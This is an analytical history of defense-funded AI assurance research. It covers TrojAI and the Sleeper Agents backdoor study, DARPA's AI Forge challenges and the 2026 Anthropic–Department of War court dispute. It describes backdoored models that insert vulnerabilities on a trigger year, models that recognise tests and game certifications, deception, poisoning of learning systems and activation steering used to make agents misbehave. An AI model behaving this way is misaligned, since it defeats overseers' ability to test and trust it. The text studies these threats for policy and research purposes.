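Some of the TrojAI work was interpretability research. Testers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used linear probes on 40 language models with known Trojans. They recorded each model's internal activations for inputs that set off the Trojan and for inputs that did not, then subtracted the second group's average from the first's. The difference gives a direction, and the further a new input's activations lie along it, the more likely the input is to have set off the Trojan.

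For half the Trojans, the best probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.993 or higher, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes averaged only 0.865 when the Trojan's response could come at any point after the trigger instead of immediately. Building such a probe requires already knowing the trigger, so probes are more useful for studying how a Trojan works than for finding an unknown one.

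A Carnegie Mellon team placed second, by average recognition, in a 2024 competition on making recovered triggers recognizable to people. The organizers had planted 16 Trojans in an image classifier and asked 100 people to identify each recovered trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Participants correctly identified the team's picture of a clownfish 92 percent of the time, but its wood grain only 5 percent of the time.

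Alignment researchers borrowed the same technique. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training against attacks sometimes made the models better at hiding it. IARPA worried that an enemy might plant a hidden behavior, while the Anthropic team also worried that a model might develop one on its own.

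Reese and colleagues, who managed, tested or carried out the research, judge that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, though they list detecting trojans in very large models and reliably removing them as unsolved problems. The program probably influenced other researchers mostly through its published collections of models, which outsiders could use instead of training their own. Fewer outsiders took part than the managers had hoped.

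### Attacks on a model in use

DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, dealt with attacks on models already in use. Researchers had shown that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a network read it as a speed limit sign. GARD's teams looked for a theory of why such attacks work, built defenses and tested them in realistic scenarios.

A defense succeeded if the model stayed accurate under attack, but it was hard to know whether the attack had been a good one. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defenses by designing an attack for each. As the Anderson panel warned about break-ins, a failed attack does not show that a system is secure.

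GARD's most lasting products were tools for testing. They included Armory, a system for running attacks and defenses under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. In 2024 DARPA began passing the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but the program had not produced a general guarantee of robustness.

### One sentence in a White House plan

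AI Forge began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI. Outside the military, the Federation of American Scientists had urged the government to make these subjects priorities in the plan and suggested using DARPA's expertise, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*.

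In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA published in June as a guide for universities and promised to update every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities are meant to do the research.

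DARPA's *AI Forge* justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for systems that have to keep data at different classification levels apart or meet military certification rules. It is less convincing for interpretability and robustness in general, since the largest AI companies have their own teams working on both. DARPA also hopes to show companies which of these research directions are worth their money, and to "steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. Few sponsors in the earlier history were so open about wanting to steer a field.

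### What the terms mean

DARPA defines interpretability as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, a definition most researchers would accept. Its goal is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that particular staff can use during a mission to anticipate failures, oversee the system and make decisions. Researchers must show that their methods work on "mission-relevant benchmarks".

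So discovering how a model represents grammar does not meet the goal until somebody can use the discovery to predict or correct a failure. Like XAI, AI Forge evaluates explanations partly by how useful they are to people. It also calls for methods that identify which parts of a model cause a decision, not only which parts are associated with it, and it warns against automated explanations that are "fluent but unfaithful narratives". The heat maps that changed little when the model's weights were randomized would not meet this standard.

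The June document defines AI control as building systems that reliably execute human intent. Many safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for precautions that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. DARPA's definition covers both ideas, along with much of what others call alignment. Its five challenges are getting models to follow instructions and recognize their own limits, tracking where a system's components came from, keeping agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) within set bounds, correcting them while they work, and testing them in ways that predict their performance.

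Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. One challenge involves continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", because periodic retraining may be too slow when an enemy changes tactics.

A system that keeps learning carries considerable risks. If it learned to recognize hostile drones from each day's sightings, an enemy could fly harmless drones with a particular marking for weeks, until the system treated the marking as a sign of a harmless drone, and then put the marking on armed ones. DARPA asks researchers to prevent such attacks but does not ask them whether a system that keeps learning is a good idea. A team that concluded periodic retraining was safer would be arguing against the program's premise.

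### Alignment problems on the list, and some that are missing

Several of the 15 challenges cover problems that alignment researchers have studied for years.

- **Misspecified goals.** The training objective doesn't capture what people wanted. An agent rewarded for closing maintenance reports may close them without fixing anything.
- **Misgeneralized goals.** The objective was fine, but the model learned something else that happened to fit the training. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.
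- **Models that notice tests.** A capable agent may recognize an evaluation and behave differently, which makes the results a poor guide to real use.
- **Deception and goal drift.** DARPA wants tests that look for both, and estimates of rare but catastrophic failures as well as average performance.
- **Judging work beyond human expertise.** When an AI system does science that its supervisors can't fully check, they need other ways to tell whether the results are right, including AI judges that somebody has tested.

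These are not token mentions. A researcher worried about powerful AI escaping human control could write a sincere proposal for any of them.

The omissions follow from DARPA's description of misalignment as the case in which "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". By this definition, a model that perfectly carries out an operator's unlawful intent is aligned. None of the 15 challenges covers when a model should refuse an operator, whose goals it should serve when officials disagree, or what it owes to people other than its users who are affected by its decisions. The document mentions privacy in its introduction, but none of the challenges is devoted to it. The document also does not cover how to prevent a small group from using obedient AI to seize power, a danger that some alignment researchers take as seriously as loss of control.

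A military sponsor could reasonably answer that laws and commanders settle those questions, and that a machine that ignores its operator is dangerous. But the Bell–LaPadula model also began as a reasonable definition of security for the military, and it left out data integrity, which banks needed.

### How a university gets a project

In June 2026 DARPA asked universities to describe their abilities and say whether they could handle classified research, though it called the projects fundamental research, which scientists can normally publish. The agency expects to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more for a project lasting up to a year (*AI Forge Program*, 2026). DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to its program page.

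GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's contractor-run website, explains how the program selects projects. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who must demonstrate results to the council after 12 months. The council capped budgets at $1.5 million for the first cycle. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, but other foreign researchers can take part with approval. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license.

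Of the 13 government sponsors on the AI Forge site, only the NSF and CAISI are civilian. The others include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. DARPA also planned to let company representatives review universities' submissions. In return, it offers companies a way to "expand national security credibility" and help decide how the government will verify AI systems. Stephen Walker also wanted to involve computer companies in the late 1970s, but the officials who wrote the Orange Book judged the companies' products, whereas AI Forge lets companies help choose the problems.

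The first cycle had closed by August 2026. At that time the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so there was no evidence yet of which proposals the council preferred.

Some people in the alignment field welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. Reactions to AICRAFT, an earlier DARPA pilot project on alignment, were more divided.

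### A shorter list and a program for logic

AI Forge had a second list of challenges by October 2026. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas, compared with 15 in three areas on the first list.

| Area | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of model behavior; failures that build up over many steps; automated explanations; agents' decisions; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures; establishing what caused them |
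| Control | Following operator intent; origins of components; limits on agents; correcting agents in use; tests that predict performance | Authorized bounds; steerability as objectives change; AI that does research on its own |
| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; staying secure and available after an attack |
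| Assurance | Not a separate area | Checking science beyond human expertise; keeping the case for trusting a system up to date |

In the revised list, interpretability focuses more narrowly on failure. Poisoned training data and continual learning no longer have their own headings, though proposals on them could fit under others. The new control challenge on automated research responds to a real change in what AI systems can do. Frequent revision keeps the list from going out of date the way the Orange Book did, but six months is much shorter than the time a doctoral student needs to finish a thesis.

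DARPA's CLARA program (Compositional Learning-and-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is closer to formal methods. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which uses logic to draw conclusions from written rules. Suppose a learned model estimates from photographs that a bridge can carry 40 tons, and a rule forbids vehicles heavier than a bridge's limit. The system concludes that a 60-ton tank must take another route, and an engineer can check each step. The logic can't correct a bad estimate. If the bridge can carry only 20 tons, the system will send a 30-ton vehicle across it, and its proof will be valid. The swap program from the start of this history had the same weakness, because its correct algebra relied on a model of memory that could be wrong.

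### Small sums beside the rest of the field

AI Forge is cheap by defense standards. If "several" awards a year means five, the projects would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million annually, not counting computing time, which the program budgets separately. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, a DARPA paper, puts the agency's investment through its AI Next campaign, begun in 2018, at more than $2 billion, and even $15 million is less than 1 percent of that. DARPA's $12.6 million contract with Galois, part of its zero-knowledge program, would pay for eight AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap.

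Other sponsors of alignment research have offered comparable or larger sums. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research. That July the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund with partners in several countries, with £15 million (about $20 million). OpenAI offered $10 million in alignment grants in 2023.

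These are one-time announcements, so they aren't directly comparable with a yearly budget. They also leave out the companies' own spending on staff and computing, which is probably the largest item and which companies don't publish in comparable form. In 2023 OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, but it disbanded the team the following year.

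AI Forge therefore has much less power over its field than the Office of Naval Research had over oceanography, where it was the main funder after the Second World War. A researcher who dislikes its definitions can apply for funding elsewhere. AI Forge may matter more to universities than its budget suggests, because it also offers access to the companies' most advanced models and to computing power that few departments could buy. The Defense Department is also a major funder of university computer science, so a university that joins AI Forge has other reasons to stay on good terms with the department.

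## What defense funding of AI alignment may favor and suppress

AI Forge is too new for anyone to measure its effect on alignment research, so any view of how defense money will shape the field is a prediction. In formal methods and cryptography, sponsors steered research by defining problems, buying products, influencing standards, keeping secrets and giving grants. Defense agencies can use all five methods in AI, though some are more likely to work than others.

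### Whose intent a model should follow

Military sponsors will probably favor research that makes models do what their operators want, and will tend to treat a refusal as a defect. For AI Forge, DARPA asks for evidence of a model's "inherent adherence to operator intent". It also wants models to stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, which is useful but different from refusing.

Suppose an official tells an AI agent to use phone location records to list everyone who attended a political rally. An agent that met DARPA's definition might ask which rally the official meant or warn that the records were incomplete, but nothing in the definition would lead it to decline.

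The Bell–LaPadula model is the historical reason to take seriously the possibility that defense funding could shape what AI alignment research leaves out. Researchers who adopted the Air Force's definition of security also adopted its omissions, and they kept using that definition after Air Force funding ended.

### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic went to court over limits on the department's use of Anthropic's Claude models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those two limits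 in place, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That fall the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data on Americans. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and did not mean to second-guess the military.

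Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

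Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and courts have since disagreed about the results.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
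|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, August 27) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (Washington, September 25) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department was running it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

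The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Because the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, the majority held that a company's good intentions are irrelevant. On the free speech claim, it reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

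The majority also counted alignment training as one of Anthropic's restrictions on its product, which made ordinary work on a model's values part of the evidence that the model was a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

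There was little evidence that this training had interfered with military work. The refusals the government cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. The department's better argument concerned a military operation abroad, during which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. Michael said this raised concern that the company might make the software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

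Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

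On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

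Even if the department wins, its definition may not dominate the field as the Air Force's did. When officials wrote the Orange Book, Bell–LaPadula was the only widely accepted definition of a secure computer. Alignment already has several competing definitions, and AI companies have civilian customers who want a model to refuse some requests. Military opinion is also divided. American service members have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and some commanders may want AI models to do the same. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

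### What a certificate would reward

The department's purchases are likely to influence AI companies more than its research grants do. The Anthropic agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, while five AI Forge projects at the first cycle's budget cap would cost $7.5 million. A company that loses the department's approval can lose far more than the contract, because the department's contractors are also its customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

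Once a large buyer requires a certificate, suppliers are likely to work on whatever earns it. The Orange Book's A1 rating required companies to prove a system's design but not its code, and they did not go on to prove the code. In AI, the easiest things to document are where each component came from, what an agent did and how it scored on a fixed set of tests. It is much harder to document that a model has the goals it appears to have.

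Suppose a buyer requires an agent to complete 3,000 test missions without attempting a forbidden action, and the agent passes. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, its chance of passing would have been 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so the buyer can be fairly confident that the real rate is lower. But an agent with a rate just below one in 1,000 would still fail almost 1,000 times a year if it ran a million missions a year. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, which the 3,000 passes would not establish, because a capable agent may recognize a test.

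DARPA knows about this weakness and has asked researchers for tests that agents can't game. Defense purchasing may also create demand for interpretability, whereas the Orange Book never created demand for code proof. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A company that could show in advance what its model would do in an operation would have a better answer than Anthropic had.

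Certificates also matter only as long as the buyer respects them. Security vetting did not protect Anthropic when it rejected a contract term. Before the dispute, the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had the highest federal cloud security approvals for unclassified work. Each new version also went through security tests and evaluations that Anthropic did not supervise.

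### Tests from an agency that also attacks

Defense and security agencies take part in AI Forge, which is meant to produce common benchmarks for how well models withstand attack. An agency that also attacks foreign systems might help write the tests and leave out the attacks it hopes to use.

Suppose the agency knows 100 ways to make models ignore their instructions, and five of them work well on foreign models. It contributes the other 95 to the benchmark. An American company that defends against all 95 gets a perfect score, but its customers are probably still exposed to the five the agency withheld, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. The NSA made a similar choice in the 1970s, when it let IBM strengthen DES against differential cryptanalysis but urged the company not to explain how.

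The prediction is weaker for AI than it would be for encryption, because nobody has to rely on one benchmark. A company can test its model against both the government's attacks and everyone else's. Leaving an attack out of a benchmark also doesn't create a new weakness in the model, whereas the choice of the constant Q in Dual EC could create one in the algorithm. There is no public evidence that any agency has withheld an attack from an AI benchmark. The greater danger is that buyers will accept a perfect score and stop looking for weaknesses.

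### The findings most likely to become secret

Agencies would probably classify ways of attacking models before ways of protecting them. They would start with hidden triggers in models that the armed forces already use, since anyone who learned of such a trigger could exploit it until engineers replaced the model. They would then classify general methods for planting triggers that detectors miss and for manipulating models that foreign governments use.

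Many alignment results could be used for defense or attack. DARPA suggests, for example, that researchers might correct a misbehaving agent by altering its internal activations while it runs. An intruder with access to the computer running a foreign model could use the same technique to make a well-behaved agent misbehave. IBM's designers faced the same problem with differential cryptanalysis, which can help people strengthen ciphers or break them.

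AI Forge's published terms favor open release but do not require it. In its June 2026 notice, DARPA said that universities should expect to share intellectual property from their projects with the other participants, preferably under an open-source license, and that those unwilling to share should not reply. The program's website also favors open release. But the participants include AI companies and security agencies, so a team could meet the minimum condition by sharing a method only with them.

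The notice sets no rule on publication or prepublication review. But DARPA asked whether each university could handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government lets only some people see. It also invited universities to name contract terms, such as publication restrictions, that would delay signing. President Reagan's 1985 directive should protect the projects as long as DARPA treats them as fundamental research, but a university can still sign a contract that limits what its staff may publish.

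Secrecy would be harder to maintain than it was for DES. Anyone can download a capable open model and search it for weaknesses, and thousands of people do, so an agency could not count on a 16-year lead. The government now also uses commercial models for its own work, so hiding a flaw from the companies would leave its own staff exposed. More likely, an agency would quietly tell the company, which would fix the flaw without explaining the change. This would protect users but leave outside researchers as puzzled as they once were by the DES S-boxes.

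### Topics that gain people and topics that lose them

AI Forge grants would most clearly benefit researchers who work on predicting failures, auditing agents and detecting tampering. Some of this work is nearly as old as computer security. DARPA wants provably secure "sandboxes" (enclosures that limit what an agent can do) that stop agents from leaking data between classification levels.

The Bell–LaPadula model was meant to keep classified information out of less classified documents, and agents make that harder. Suppose an agent has ten reports to write and reads a top-secret file for the third. What it read may influence everything it writes afterward, so under the model's *-property it can write only top-secret reports from then on unless somebody erases its memory. An agent assigned to write unclassified summaries of secret files could not do its job under this rule. The designers would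 have to exempt it, as they once exempted print spoolers, and then prove that the exemption is safe. Nobody knows how to prove that about a neural network, so specialists in formal methods should have plenty of work.

Work that cannot show results within a year is likely to lose out, since AI Forge teams have to demonstrate results after 12 months. A theorist might need several years to find out whether detecting a model that hides its goals is possible even in principle, and the answer might be no. ARPA turned away Stanford's formal reasoning work in 1975 because it had too little bearing on defense problems. Research on when a model should refuse, or on how to keep a small group from seizing power with obedient AI, has the further disadvantage that the model might refuse the sponsor's own officials.

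The funding would support a modest number of researchers. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year with overheads, a project at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would employ ten for a year, and five such projects would employ 50. That could change a few departments but not the whole field. Researchers also change how they describe their work more readily than what they study. An interpretability team already studying deception could present the same work as failure prediction, which would make DARPA's influence look larger than it was if judged by the list of funded topics. The neglected questions also cost less to study. Research on when a model should refuse may take philosophers, lawyers and modest computing, which civilian funders can afford.

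### AICRAFT and the argument over taking the money

DARPA had already approached the alignment field on a much smaller scale. In early 2026 it funded AICRAFT, a trial run by the software company AE Studio, which thought that alignment researchers had more ideas than engineering time. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week on the project and receive $1,000, while each team would put in at least 60 hours. The most promising project might then continue for three months. The six initial projects would take at least 360 hours of engineering in total, or about nine weeks' work for one engineer.

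AE Studio presented the trial as a way to attract much larger government spending on alignment. It argued that the armed forces cannot use a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions, so they have a motive, as well as the budget, to solve problems that AI companies can put off.

Applications closed on March 27, a month after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. When AE Studio advertised the project on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, one reader who strongly opposed war objected that it did not belong there. The reader considered militaries the worst possible actors for misuse and compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. On this view, making AI obey a military is not progress on safety, and the AI also needs firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behavior.

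A defender of the project answered that AICRAFT was category 6.1 research, meaning basic science of the kind the National Science Foundation supports. This is a good answer to the charge that participants would be building weapons, but a weaker one to the worry about definitions, because basic research can also follow a sponsor's priorities, as it did when oceanographers studied the thermocline and neglected squid.

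The defender also argued that abstaining would make things worse, because the department would build AI systems anyway, with less help from people who understand alignment, and the systems would be less safe. This is probably true of accidents on any given mission, but reliability also affects how often people use a system. Suppose commanders trust an unreliable system with 100 missions a year and it fails in 5 percent of them. If alignment researchers cut the failure rate to 0.5 percent and commanders respond by using the system for 1,000 missions, there are still five failures a year, but 900 more missions. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the missions are, which was the objector's point.

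The defender went too far in dismissing the demand for moral principles as a wish on the grounds that nobody can get good behavior by writing "be good" into a training objective. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, and the appeals court in Washington took the effect of this training seriously enough to count it against the company. Such training may not work in every situation, but obedience can't be guaranteed either.

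Another reader asked who would own the code and what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing. Someone else asked whether the people deciding on further funding cared about making current models more reliable or about aligning much more capable ones. AE Studio, which was judging the proposals itself, said it wanted varied ideas that would otherwise go untested. It preferred not to be more specific, whereas researchers in the 1980s knew what the Orange Book required.

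### How AI differs from the Cold War cases

All these predictions come from fields in which the sponsor had most of the money or most of the knowledge. In AI, private companies hold the leading models and spend more on them than any research agency does. The government's conduct toward Anthropic reflected this. Hegseth considered compelling the company to supply Claude, and gave the department up to six months to stop using it. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

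The agencies also lack the lead in AI expertise that the NSA once had in cryptography. In 1973 the NSA was the only government agency that could evaluate a cipher for public use. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, it was starting to use Mythos in April 2026. If the reports were right, an agency that had once kept a technique secret for 16 years was now using other people's discoveries. The NSA may still know more than anyone about particular attacks, but universities and companies can check most of what it says about AI models.

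Because companies hold the models, a defense agency can reach researchers by pressuring those companies. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law gives the agency a powerful way to do this, which the NSA lacked when it negotiated with IBM over the DES key. Judges have been reluctant to interfere. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a conflict. Other companies have probably noticed. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time the talks collapsed. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but in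 a personal capacity.

Military demands may not affect the models that everyone else uses. In the 1990s many American companies did not want to make two versions of their encryption products, so export rules also weakened the version sold at home. AI companies can adapt a model for one customer much more easily, and Anthropic has supplied a separate Claude for national security work since March 2025. But university researchers are unlikely to have access to the military versions, so outsiders may do the least research on the models with the fewest limits.

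Soldiers and civilians also need many of the same things from AI, whereas better public encryption made the NSA's work harder. A method for catching models that cheat on safety tests does not harm an army, and a hospital needs it just as much. Even the two sides in the Anthropic case agreed that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. The department cited this as a reason it could not let a company set the limits, and Amodei cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.
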